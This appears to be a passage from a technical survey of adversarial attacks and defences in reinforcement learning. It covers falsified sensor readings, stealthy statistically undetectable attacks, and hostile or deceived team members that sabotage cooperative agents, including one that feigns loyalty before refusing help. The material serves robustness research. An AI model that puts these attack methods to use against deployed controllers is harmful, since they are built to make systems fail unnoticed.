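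Exact POMDP solvers can't handle a simulated robot with dozens of sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues used learning to approximate solutions for both the agent and the attacker, in a method they call alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The agent and the attacker each have a neural network, and in every round each network learns from one batch of experience while the other stays fixed. The attacker's network outputs a change to the readings. If the change is too large, the program reduces it to fit the allowed set.

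Since the agent faces a POMDP in its half of the round, some agents also used a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past readings and actions from step to step. A final variant added the earlier smoothness penalty.

They trained 21 agents for most combinations of method and robot, attacked each agent in six ways, and reported the one with median robustness. Some of the attacks have adjustable settings, so each agent faced hundreds of attackers. The table shows the reported agent's lowest average score against any of these attackers.

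| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no memory | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Standard, with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| Smoothness penalty, no memory | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA, with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA, with memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

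Memory alone helped little, presumably because an agent trained without false readings has no reason to learn to check its readings. Under ATLA, agents with memory did better on all four robots. The penalty mattered most for Ant, which has 111 sensor readings, while the others have 11 or 17. An attacker who can alter more inputs has more ways to exploit the network itself, which is the weakness the penalty addresses.

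The paper's text says that ATLA without memory beats the smoothness penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but in its reported scores the smoothness penalty does better on both. The evidence favours combining all three ingredients. That combination still lost between 16% and 46% of its normal score under attack, and on three of the four robots its normal score was below that of the undefended agent.

These scores are also only upper limits on what the agents can guarantee, because a stronger attacker, such as one that tracks the agent's memory, might lower them. When Zhang and colleagues used their learned attacker against agents trained with the 2020 penalty, it was, on every robot, the most damaging of the six attacks.

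### Defences up to 2026

Both ideas have had many successors. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), for example, applies alternating training to algorithms that reuse old experience. Most tests of the defences listed in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) still use Atari games and the same family of simulated robots.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) directly compares the two approaches. The attack uses models fitted to 20 recorded episodes, without access to the victim's network. On a simulated driving task, it raised the undefended controller's average safety cost to 96.8. Controllers trained on attacked or noisy readings still had costs of 65 to 72, although they had coped well with random errors. The best controller with a smoothness penalty had a cost of 0.8, which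 rose to 7.5 against an attacker who could use its gradients. Each defence had only one trained controller per task, so the exact ratios may not hold, but the penalty lowered the cost on every task.

Other defences make explicit use of the victim's history. The cautious defender on the 5×5 grid, which planned for the worst case over a list of possible states, used a method by Sun and Zheng. Venkatesh and colleagues also tried it on a continuous version of that grid, where the attacker could shift each coordinate by up to half a step. They averaged the results over ten training runs:

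| Defender | No attack | Attacker matched to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 4.08 | −20.75 |
| Worst case over states that fit the current reading | −0.55 | −26.02 |
| Worst case over states that fit the whole history | 3.67 | 1.98 |

Caution removed most of the damage when the defender had memory, but was worse than no defence when it didn't. The defender in the last row knew exactly how its actions moved it, so it could rule out false positions more easily than most real systems could. Venkatesh and colleagues also found that most of the protection came from the rule for choosing actions rather than from how the agent had learned its values. This means an agent can't do the cautious reasoning only in training and then act quickly without it.

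In Atari games, Sun and Zheng's agents have to learn which states are possible. When there was no attacker, the agents' caution lowered their scores slightly in Pong (19.9 instead of 21) and more in Freeway (28.8 instead of 34).

Testing now requires a lot of computation. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that evaluating six methods against learned attackers takes about 8,292 processor-hours for each simulated robot, before any tuning. A proof would avoid the search for ever stronger attackers. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered a guaranteed score impossible for most tasks, but newer work, including *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), proves guarantees on performance.

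Any such result, proved or measured, applies only to the chosen $B(s)$. Most experiments allow the same error $\epsilon$ in every reading, although real sensors differ in accuracy. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) gives each reading its own limit, which can vary with the state, and retests the smoothness penalty, ATLA and a later defence under these limits. Venkatesh and colleagues exclude attacks that use image-generating models to change the meaning of a scene, because these images fall outside the usual limits. A modeller could enlarge $B(s)$ to include them, but the attacker would then have more false observations to choose from in every state, and the value the victim can guarantee would stay the same or fall.

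## What does a partially observable stochastic game add?

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) can represent an attacker that responds to the victim while the state stays hidden from the victim. A POMDP also hides the state from the victim, but its false readings are fixed in advance. In a stochastic game, the attacker can respond, but the victim sees the state. For an attack on a sensor, a one-sided POSG is usually enough, in which the attacker sees everything and the victim sees only its own actions and observations.

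### When only the attacker sees the state

In a zero-sum one-sided POSG, each round begins in a state $s$ that only the attacker sees. The victim and the attacker simultaneously choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, respectively. The game then draws the next state $s'$ and the victim's observation $o$ jointly, with probability $T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$.

In a POMDP, the victim knows the observation probabilities and can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is. In a partially observable stochastic game, the observation also depends on the attacker's action $a_2$, so the victim needs to know the attacker's policy too. For example, a robot that reads "cell 3" would have to know how often the attacker gives that report in cell 2. The attacker's best policy depends in turn on what the robot does with the report, so we have to work out the two policies together, as an equilibrium.

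In the equilibrium on the robot's grid, the attacker reports "cell 3" in both cell 2 and cell 3, and the robot follows its earlier plan of going right twice and then down. The robot learns nothing from the constant report, and the attacker can't gain by changing a report that the robot ignores. The value of the game is therefore the 0.666 that this plan guarantees.

### Turning an SA-MDP into a game

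Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that every SA-MDP has an equivalent partially observable stochastic game, using the half-step construction described earlier. Each state $s$ gets a dummy copy $\bar s$, which records the true state while the victim reads the report and acts on it.

| | First half-step | Second half-step |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | $\bar s$ |
| Attacker's options | any report in $B(s)$ | a dummy move |
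| Victim's options | a dummy move | any action $a$ |
| Victim then observes | the report | a blank signal |
| Next state | $\bar s$, with certainty | $s'$, with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ |
| Reward | 0 | $R(s,a)/\sqrt{\gamma}$ |

Suppose the robot is in cell 2 and the attacker reports "3". The game moves to the dummy copy of cell 2, and the robot sees only the "3". If the robot goes down, it falls into the hole with probability 0.8, because the dummy copy has the same transition probabilities as cell 2. As before, the discount factor is $\sqrt\gamma$ per half-step.

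The construction needs action sets that depend on the state, which the standard definition of a one-sided POSG doesn't have. The attacker's set in state $s$ has to be $B(s)$, or the attacker could make reports that the SA-MDP forbids. The victim's set can change only in ways the victim can already detect, since otherwise the available actions would reveal the hidden state. The victim can detect these changes because the blank signal indicates which half-step comes next. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore define a "constrained" game with state-dependent action sets and extend an existing solution method to it. A modeller could instead keep the standard definition by treating every forbidden report as some fixed permitted one. This would preserve the value of the game, but several strategies in the game would then correspond to one in the SA-MDP.

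Each strategy in the constrained game matches exactly one strategy in the SA-MDP, and matching strategies earn the same value. An approximate equilibrium of either model is also an approximate equilibrium of the other, with the same margin of error.

The solution method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the game's value and narrows the gap between them. For the lower bound, it collects plans for the victim and records the value each plan guarantees from each possible state. "Right twice, then down" guarantees the robot 0.759 if it is in cell 2 and 0.790 if it is in cell 3. Going down from the outset guarantees 0 in cell 2 and 0.976 in cell 3. The victim can follow such a plan without estimating where it is, so it doesn't need to know the attacker's rule.

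### Why the starting state has to be specified

The victim's best policy can depend on its starting state, even if it has unlimited memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved this using the example of three states and two actions, with an attacker who makes $S_3$ look like $S_1$. If the victim first chooses $A_2$ at step $n$ with probability $q$, it loses at least $q\gamma^n$ of the 100 it could have earned from $S_3$.

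A count shows that the overall conflict is large, even though the shortfall in this proof could be tiny. Suppose the attacker always reports $S_1$, and the same actions are carried out from all three starting states side by side. $A_1$ leaves each copy where it is and $A_2$ moves each copy one place around the cycle, so the three copies are always in three different states. $A_1$ gives a reward of 1 in two of those states, and $A_2$ gives a reward of 1 in only one. The three copies together can therefore get at most 2 per step, or 200 in total, although a policy designed for any one starting state could get 100 from it.

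The solution method therefore takes the starting-state probabilities as an input. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that, once these are fixed, an equilibrium exists and the victim's equilibrium policies are exactly those with the best worst case. For example, if all three starting states are equally likely, always choosing $A_1$ earns 66.7 on average, and by the count above no policy can guarantee more.

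### Memory can help either side

Kaplowitz and colleagues also built a small game to measure what memory is worth. The victim moves twice. Opening with A leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and opening with B leads to state 1 or state 2. (Opening with C is too costly to consider.) The attacker then reports a state, and the victim's second move determines its payoff:

| True state | Possible reports | A | B | C |
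|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 or 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Against a Markovian attacker, whose report depends only on the true state, the victim can guarantee an average of 0.25. Before the game, the victim tosses a coin to choose between two policies. One opens with A, then plays B if the report is "2" and C otherwise. The other opens with B, then plays B if the report is "3" and A otherwise. In state 2, with either report, one policy earns 2 and the other loses 1, for an average of 0.5. State 2 comes up half the time and the other states give 0, so the overall average is 0.25.

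An attacker that remembers the opening can lower the value from 0.25 to 0. It reports "3" after A and "2" after B, whatever the true state, so the victim learns nothing about the state from the report. The victim's best second move is then always B, which wins 2 or loses 2 with equal probability.

The figure of 0.25 already gives the victim a little memory, because it has to remember the coin toss. A victim that randomises afresh at each move can guarantee only 0, even against the Markovian attacker. (The paper's appendix lists a single policy without any coin toss as the victim's equilibrium strategy. It is a best reply to the attacker's rule, but a Markovian attacker who knew the policy could push its value down to −1.5.)

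In the Atari game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, memory helped the victim instead. Kaplowitz and colleagues listed every state the game could reach in the first twelve decisions, each lasting 30 frames, and then solved that part of the game.

With the standard starting screen, attacks on the observations could do no harm, because the best plan doesn't depend on what the screen shows. The experiment therefore used two starting screens, each half the time. These were found by searching for a pair similar enough for the attacker to pass one off as the other. The attacker could change each image by a total distance of 500, which is about 2.7 grey levels out of 256 per pixel if spread evenly.

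| Situation | Victim's value |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.857 |
| Attack, both sides with memory | 0.817 |
| Attack, both sides Markovian | 0.759 |

Giving both sides memory removed about three fifths of the damage, because the victim could use its history to detect false reports. The middle figure is accurate to within 0.0002, while the last is approximate. The starting screens were chosen to make the attack possible, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about Freeway in general. But the two experiments show that a test with memoryless players can overstate or understate a victim's robustness.

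### One game for four kinds of attack

An SA-MDP can represent only attacks that falsify the victim's observations. McMahan and colleagues define a game that also covers attacks on the state, the action and the reward. They start from the meta-MDP, in which the attacker moves four times per step and the victim's policy is fixed. They then add a fifth move for the victim, which makes it a player.

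The first two moments are the same as in the meta-MDP. The game then enters the new meta-state $(s,o^\dagger,\varnothing)$, where $o^\dagger$ is the reading the robot receives and $\varnothing$ is an empty slot for its action. The robot sees only $o^\dagger$ and fills the slot. The attacker's last two moves then follow as before. Only one player moves at a time, so the game doesn't need dummy moves. The discount factor is $\gamma^{1/5}$, since each original step now takes five moments.

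The printed definition contains an error. When the attacker has chosen $o^\dagger$, the game should move to $(s,o^\dagger,\varnothing)$ with probability 1, but the paper gives the probability as $\pi(a\mid o^\dagger)$. This is apparently left over from the meta-MDP, where the victim's fixed policy produced an action at this point. In the game, the victim hasn't acted yet, and there is no fixed $\pi$.

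This game is also one-sided, because the attacker sees the complete meta-state and the victim sees only the reading. The victim therefore generally benefits from memory, and the attacker's best reply must account for that memory. A victim that learns its defence by playing needs an algorithm that doesn't require seeing the attacker's moves.

In a fully observable environment, only one of the four attack surfaces, observations, requires the hidden information that a partially observable stochastic game (POSG) adds. McMahan and colleagues show that if the attacker can't falsify readings in such an environment, the game becomes an ordinary turn-based stochastic game. The attacker can still move the victim, override its actions and change its rewards.

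In a reward attack, the victim's payoff in the game is the altered reward $r^\dagger$, so a forged 0 at the charging station counts as a real loss even if the robot got there. A modeller who cares whether the robot arrives would have to use the original reward instead.

### Uncertain probabilities as an opponent

A POSG can also represent attacks on the dynamics when the victim can't see the state. In a robust POMDP, some transition probabilities contain variables, such as a $p$ that can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, and an adversary called nature sets their values to hurt the victim. In Bovy and colleagues' POSG, the victim acts, the game moves to an intermediate state, and nature then sets the variables. The state also records any values that nature can no longer change.

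Bovy and colleagues allow the observation probabilities to be uncertain as well. They make the reading part of the state, so that choosing the transition probabilities also determines the readings. A sensor attack fits this format because, for each possible next state $s'$, nature chooses which reading in $B(s')$ the victim receives.

Bovy and colleagues use the term "stickiness" for when nature's choices become final. Some cases fall between the drone's dented blade, which never changes, and the wind, which always can. In one example, a town tries different positions for its drone detectors and then leaves them in place, so the chance of detection varies at first and then stays constant.

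The agent's value can depend on when nature has to choose. In one example, the agent receives one of two observations with equal probability. A variable $q$ affects the agent's prospects after either observation, but nature's best value for it is 1/3 after one and 0.1 after the other. If nature has to fix $q$ before the run, it uses 1/3 for both, and the agent's value is 66⅔. If nature can wait to see which observation occurs, the agent's value falls to 65½. Similarly, in the small game with three reported states, the Markovian attacker has to settle its reports before it knows the victim's opening, while the attacker with memory can wait.

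The order of moves can make a much larger difference. Another of their examples amounts to a choice between two bets on a prize of 300. Bet $a$ wins with probability $p$ and bet $b$ with probability $1-p$, where nature can choose any $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9. If nature moves second, it sets the chosen bet's probability of winning to 0.1, so the agent can expect 30. If nature must set $p$ first and the agent doesn't see it, the agent can choose a bet by tossing a coin and expect 150.

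Earlier papers often left these assumptions implicit. Bovy and colleagues classify six solution methods for robust POMDPs. Four let nature change its choices and move second, and the other two make it commit at the start and move first. One of the first four, by Saghafian (2018), describes a fixed but unknown model but solves the problem as if nature could keep changing it. The resulting policy is safe because it is computed against a stronger opponent than the one described, but it may be too cautious.

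Bovy and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists when the number of steps is finite, but they leave open whether one always exists with infinitely many discounted steps. Standard theorems don't apply there because nature has infinitely many values to choose from. Kaplowitz and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their attacker chooses from a finite list of reports.

### Translating in both directions

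Bovy and colleagues translate robust POMDPs into POSGs. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) also translate POSGs into robust POMDPs in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. They assume that nature chooses independently for each state and action and can change its choice at every step, and that each uncertainty set is a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners. In the game, nature then needs only one action per corner, because it can reach every other point in the set by choosing among the corners at random.

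For the reverse direction, Latha and colleagues remove the opponent's states and replace its choices with uncertain probabilities. If the opponent has two actions that lead to different distributions over next states, those distributions become the corners of an uncertainty set. The main difficulty is timing, because the opponent in the game may receive a new observation between the agent's move and its own, while nature in a robust POMDP chooses as soon as the agent has acted. They solve this by inserting a dummy state before each of the opponent's moves to deliver the observation.

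Their opponent's strategy is also slightly unusual. If the opponent can't tell several states apart, it specifies a choice for each, and the game applies the choice for the actual state. This makes no difference in the one-sided case, where the opponent knows the state.

The equivalence covers "ω-regular" objectives, which include reaching a target, avoiding a danger forever and visiting a place infinitely often. The value is the probability of success instead of a discounted reward. On the robot's grid, under the attack that confuses cells 2 and 3, if the robot goes right $n$ times after leaving cell 1 and then goes down, it reaches the charging station with probability $1-0.2^n$. Increasing $n$ brings this probability as close to 1 as the robot likes, but no policy succeeds with probability 1, because there is always some chance that the robot is still in cell 2 when it first goes down.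 Latha and colleagues treat getting arbitrarily close to probability 1 (limit-sure winning) and succeeding with probability 1 (almost-sure winning) as separate questions, and their equivalence holds for both.

For these objectives, a model without an explicit opponent can be exactly as expressive as one with an opponent. So the objection that a robust POMDP contains no attacker is about how it presents the problem.

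### Disturbances that are linked over time

The allowed set $B(s)$ in an SA-MDP does not depend on what the attacker did at the previous step, so an attacker could push a position reading five metres east at one step and five metres west at the next. Real disturbances such as wind or a drifting sensor usually change more gradually. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work on robust reinforcement learning typically studied only disturbances that are independent from step to step.

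The modeller can represent a link between consecutive disturbances in the same way as an attack budget, by adding the previous disturbance to the state and making the set of disturbances currently allowed depend on it. The victim can't see this part of the state, so its problem remains partially observable.

The link restricts the attacker, and a victim with memory can exploit that restriction. Suppose an attacker can swap the reports of cells 2 and 3 but must either swap them for the whole run or report truthfully for the whole run. The robot knows that it enters cell 2 when it leaves cell 1, so it can tell from its first report there whether the attacker is swapping. It can then correct any later swaps and earn the full 0.752, compared with 0.666 when the attacker can switch between swapping and truthful reports at any time.

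Liang and colleagues treat the problem as a partially observable two-player zero-sum game. Their method, GRAD, trains both sides towards an approximate equilibrium. On continuous-control tasks, their agents were more robust than those trained with earlier methods, whether or not the disturbances were linked over time.

### Attacks that leave the statistics unchanged

An attacker who wants to stay hidden might limit the size of each change. But small changes can still form an unusual pattern, and a large change can go unnoticed if the result looks normal. *Illusory Attacks* (2022), by Franzmeyer and colleagues, defines stealth in terms of information theory instead and describes attacks that stay undetectable even with large budgets. In the strictest case, every history of observations and actions has to be exactly as likely under the attack $\nu$ as it is without one:

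$$P_\nu(o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots)=P_{\text{no attack}}(o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots).$$

No statistical test on the victim's history can then detect the attack, however much data the victim collects.

The robot's grid allows such an attack if the robot starts in cell 2 or cell 3 with equal probability. Assume the run ends without a final reading or a visible reward, so the robot can't tell whether it reached the charging station or the hole. The attacker swaps the first report. A robot in cell 2 reads "3", goes down and, barring a slip, falls into the hole. A robot in cell 3 reads "2" and goes right, into the wall. The attacker has to make this move look as if it might have worked, so after each attempt it reports "3" with probability 0.8 and "2" with probability 0.2. Once the robot reads "3", it goes down and reaches the charging station as usual.

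The robot receives each sequence of readings exactly as often as it would without an attack, but its average value drops from 0.916 to 0.428 because every run that starts in cell 2 now fails.

An allowed set can't express this limit. Reporting "3" in cell 2 is undetectable here only because the attacker reports "2" in cell 3 equally often. If it reported truthfully in cell 3, the first reading would always be "3", and the robot would notice after enough runs. Whether a report is acceptable therefore depends on what the attacker would have done in other runs. Adding memory to the state works for budgets and linked disturbances, because those limits depend only on what has happened in the current run, but it doesn't help here. A POSG can still represent the players, states and readings, but the modeller has to impose the limit separately, by restricting which policies the attacker may use.

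## Can a Dec-POMDP contain a hostile team member?

All the agents in a Dec-POMDP share one reward, so none of them has a reason to make the team fail. An agent can still behave destructively if it follows a fixed rule.

### One reward for everyone

Two robots work in a warehouse. Robot 1 can go for a large crate, which it needs help to lift, or a small crate, which it can lift alone. Robot 2 either helps or stands idle. The table gives the team's reward.

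| Robot 1 | Robot 2 helps | Robot 2 stands idle |
|---|---|---|
| Large crate | 10 | 0 |
| Small crate | 4 | 4 |

In a Dec-POMDP, both robots receive the same reward $R$, shown in the table, and the best plan earns 10. Suppose an attacker takes over robot 2 and wants the team to earn as little as possible. Robot 2's reward is now $-R$, while robot 1's is still $R$. A single reward function can represent both only if $R=-R$, so every reward would have to be 0. Reversing the sign of every number in the table doesn't help, because robot 1 would then also try to minimize the team's original reward. With two separate reward functions, robot 2 stands idle whenever robot 1 goes for the large crate, and robot 1 can guarantee only 4.

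A modeller can still use the Dec-POMDP to calculate the team's reward if robot 2 always stands idle, but the model gives robot 2 no incentive to do so.

If the attacker follows a fixed rule, there is no need to explain why it chose that rule. Suppose robot 2 stands idle with probability $q$, whatever robot 1 does. The large crate is then worth $10(1-q)$ on average, and robot 1 should go for it if $q$ is below 0.6. Robot 2 is now part of the environment. In a bigger team, the remaining members would still share one reward and would face a smaller Dec-POMDP.

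The equivalence theorem in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* works this way for attackers who alter both readings and actions. Its proof adds the executed actions to the state, because the reward depends on them and not on the actions the agents chose.

### When the attackers are a team

Several attackers with the same goal can form a Dec-POMDP of their own. If the victims' policies are frozen and every attacker receives $-R$, the attackers share one reward, as the definition requires. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this model for attackers that falsify observations. Each attacker's action is the false observation it shows its victim, which it chooses using only that victim's history.

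Modelling the attackers requires a Dec-POMDP only because they have different information. If they all saw the full state, a modeller could treat them as one attacker who picks every false observation at once. According to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), the number of attackers also matters when they are team members, because if the other members' policies are fixed, a single attacker faces a POMDP, while several attackers face a Dec-POMDP.

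In Zhou and Liu's formulation, attackers trained for one set of victims need retraining for another, so their program searches for new victims at every step. It keeps 400 candidate combinations of victims and harmful actions, mixes them to produce new ones, and retains those with the lowest predicted team reward. It then alters the victims' observations to induce the chosen actions.

### Attacks on StarCraft teams

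Much of the evidence on hostile or deceived team members comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each unit is an agent that sees only its surroundings, and the whole team receives one reward. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes the earliest attack on such a team. The attacked team had five units of two types and fought an identical team controlled by the computer. It had learned with QMIX, a standard method that estimates a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team.

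The attacker could change the observations of one unit. Lin and colleagues first trained a policy to choose the most harmful action for that unit, treating the other four units as part of the environment. They then searched for a small change to the unit's observation that would make it choose this action.

To test the first step alone, they controlled the unit directly for 500 games with each rule:

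| How the attacked unit chooses its actions | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest value by its own estimate | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |
| Same, with a penalty for actions that are hard to induce | 9.35 | 0% |

False observations did nearly as much damage as direct control, lowering the reward to about 9.4. The unit typically walked away from its team, hid until the others were almost beaten, then approached the enemy and was killed.

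The win rates are a poor measure of how clever this sabotage was. Even a unit that acts at random reduces them to 3.4%, probably because the sides are evenly matched and four units can rarely beat five. The average reward distinguishes the rules a little better.

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reported poor results, with QMIX teams winning at most 9.4% of their games on two maps under attacks on states, actions or rewards.

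Newer attacks are stronger or need less access. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* used the same map and also attacked one unit. On average over ten random seeds, its attack reduced the team's reward more than any of the six methods compared with it, including one designed for cooperative teams.

Chen and colleagues let the attacker pick a different victim at every step. Since the attacker can't inspect the victims' networks, it trains imitations of them and uses these to compute the false observations. Across eight environments, this attack generally did more damage than four others and was harder for existing methods to detect. However, the attacker has more access during its own training, when it may take full control of the chosen agent's actions, than in the finished attack, which works only through observations.

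The attack in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* targets cooperation. It repeatedly splits the team into two groups, then hides the parts of one group's observations that reveal most about what the other group is doing. It also changes actions to make the groups' behaviour less linked. Teams trained under this attack coped better with a range of other attacks and with missing members than earlier robust teams did.

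### A limited number of hostile actions

A team could not defend itself against an attacker who can override every action of every agent. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a budget of $K$ attacks to the Dec-POMDP. The attacker sees the state $s$, the team's joint action $a$ and the number of attacks left, $k$, and may replace $a$ with another joint action. Replacing one agent's action uses up one attack.

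To keep the search manageable, Yuan and colleagues let the attacker decide only whom to attack and when. The victim then takes the action it estimates to be worst. Yuan and colleagues prove that, when the team's policies are fixed, finding the best attacker of this kind amounts to solving an MDP with state $(s,k)$ and reward $-R$, where each action selects one agent to attack or none.

In the proof, the team's joint action is $\pi(s)$, a function of the state, but the agents in the paper act on their histories. The MDP's state should therefore include the team's memory, as it does in the meta-MDP.

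A learning attacker tends to use up its limited number of attacks too early, because attacking usually increases its reward. Yuan and colleagues discourage this by penalising the attacker for straying from a reference policy that seldom attacks. They also keep an archive of attackers that differ in which agents they attack and when, since a team that trains against one attacker may learn to beat only that one. Training then alternates between the team and the attackers. On several StarCraft maps, the resulting teams were at least as robust as those trained with other methods, including when the number of attacks in testing differed from training.

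Lee and colleagues built their Wolfpack attack on this model. To predict which teammates will help the first victim, they calculate how much the loss from the first attack would change each teammate's estimates of its own actions, and pick those whose estimates would change most. Teams trained with earlier robust methods were highly vulnerable to the attack, presumably because they had learned to compensate for only one attacked agent at a time.

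### Secret types

An agent whose teammate has turned hostile may not know which teammate it is. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, represent this with the Bayesian adversarial robust Dec-POMDP:

$$(N,\;S,\;\Theta,\;\{O_i\},\;Z,\;\{A_i\},\;P^{\alpha},\;T,\;R,\;\gamma).$$

The new components are $\Theta$ and $P^\alpha$. Before each run, nature draws a type $\theta_i$ for every agent, 0 for loyal and 1 for hostile. The types stay the same for the whole run, and the loyal agents don't see them. Every agent chooses an action $a_i$ as usual, but $P^\alpha$ replaces the action of a hostile agent with one from the attacker's policy $\hat\pi_i$. If $\bar a_i$ is the action that agent $i$ carries out, then

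$$P^\alpha(\bar a\mid a,\hat\pi,\theta)=\prod_i\Big[(1-\theta_i)\,\mathbf 1[\bar a_i=a_i]+\theta_i\,\hat\pi_i(\bar a_i\mid h_i,\theta)\Big],$$

where $h_i$ is that agent's history. Li and colleagues assume that at most one agent is hostile in any run.

A team can weigh the possible types in two ways. Earlier methods for robust teams, in Li and colleagues' reading, use the prior $p(\theta)$ throughout, even after an agent has started to behave suspiciously. Li and colleagues use the updated belief $p(\theta\mid h)$:

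$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid h)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta\Big].$$

The crates show the difference. Suppose robot 2 is hostile with probability 0.5. A hostile robot 2 never helps, and a loyal one helps nine times in ten because its gripper sometimes jams. The large crate is worth $0.5\times0.9\times10=4.5$ on average, slightly more than the small one, so robot 1 should try it. If no help comes, Bayes' rule gives

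$$p(\text{hostile}\mid\text{no help})=\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times0.1}\approx0.91.$$

If no help comes, another large crate would be worth only 0.82, so robot 1 should switch to small crates. If help comes, robot 2 must be loyal. Over two rounds without discounting, robot 1 earns 9 on average if it keeps using the prior, 10.75 if it updates, and 13 if it knows robot 2's type from the start.

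The robot's reward depends on which probabilities it uses after it has seen something, not on whether it plans in advance. A plan made before the run could earn the same 10.75 by including the instruction "if no help comes, switch to small crates".

The update also relies on knowing how a hostile robot behaves. Suppose the second round's rewards are ten times as large. A hostile robot 2 can now help with the first crate, convince robot 1 of its loyalty, and then refuse to help with the second. The team earns 10 instead of the 40 it would have earned if robot 2 had refused from the start. As with false readings in a POSG, the belief and the attacker's policy depend on each other.

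Li and colleagues prove that policies based on the updated belief do at least as well, in the limit of a long run, as policies based on the prior. They argue that the belief converges to the true type. It may not converge if a hostile agent behaves exactly like a loyal one, but such an agent does no harm until its behavior changes. They also show that an equilibrium exists for stationary policies, but that it may require random actions, whereas an ordinary Dec-POMDP always has an optimal deterministic policy.

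An agent in a deployed team can't apply Bayes' rule exactly, because it doesn't know its teammates' policies. Li and colleagues instead trained a network to estimate the types from an agent's history, using the true types as training labels. They tested the method on a small matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. The uneven battle is a better test than an even one, since three loyal units can still beat three enemies. For each method, they trained five teams, froze them, and trained a new attacker against every member in turn.

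In all three environments, the teams that updated their beliefs earned close to the highest reward possible under attack and did as well as teams that received the true types. Teams that used the prior did worse in the StarCraft battle. In one game, the hostile unit moved forward and two damaged units retreated, apparently expecting it to cover them. This left another weak unit exposed, and the enemy destroyed it.

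The tests also included random teammates, false observations and attackers trained against other teams. On average across these tests, the belief-based method scored about 6% higher than the other methods in the two simpler environments and 25% higher in StarCraft. It also worked against false observations, despite no training on them. Li and colleagues explain that a deceived agent harms its team through its actions, so its teammates can treat it like a hostile one. This explanation applies when the attacker deceives one agent, as in these tests, but if every agent is deceived, none has the reliable information needed to compensate.

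*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* also allows an unknown set of agents to be hostile, but it trains the team without any attacks and uses that experience to estimate how the team would perform in the worst cases.

### When every agent may see something false

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends the SA-MDP to a team of agents that share one reward. In its state-adversarial Markov game, each agent has its own attacker, who sees the true state and shows the agent a state from an allowed set, so two agents can receive different reports of the same state. If the attackers' rules are fixed, they become the observation function of a Dec-POMDP.

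Han and colleagues illustrate the strategic case with two agents, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Only whether the agents choose the same action matters:

| True state | Same action | Different actions |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | reward 1, go to $S_2$ | reward 0, stay |
| $S_2$ | reward 0, go to $S_1$ | reward 1, stay |

The attackers may report either state at any time.

| Team's policy | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ |
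|---|---|---|
| Normal optimum, no attack | 100 | 100 |
| Normal optimum, strongest attack | 0 | 0 |
| Each agent tosses its own coin | 50 | 50 |
| Both always choose $A_1$ | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| One always chooses $A_1$, the other $A_2$ | 0 | 100 |

(The paper gives the values in the last two rows to every deterministic policy that would lead to the same action in both states, or to different actions in both, under truthful reports. This is too generous. If an agent's action depends on its report, its attacker can choose that action, and the team earns nothing.)

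As with a single agent, no memoryless policy is best from both states. Earning 100 from $S_2$ requires different actions at every step, but those actions earn 0 from $S_1$. Han and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium that holds from every state may not exist either. Each state taken alone has an equilibrium, but the agents don't know which state they are in, and the equilibria of different states can require different behaviour.

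Their solution is to give each starting state a probability and choose a policy that maximises the average worst-case value. Such a policy always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. If both starts in the example are equally likely, no policy can guarantee more than 50, because when the reported state never changes, exactly one of the two starts earns a reward at each step. The same kind of count gives the bound for the three-state SA-MDP.

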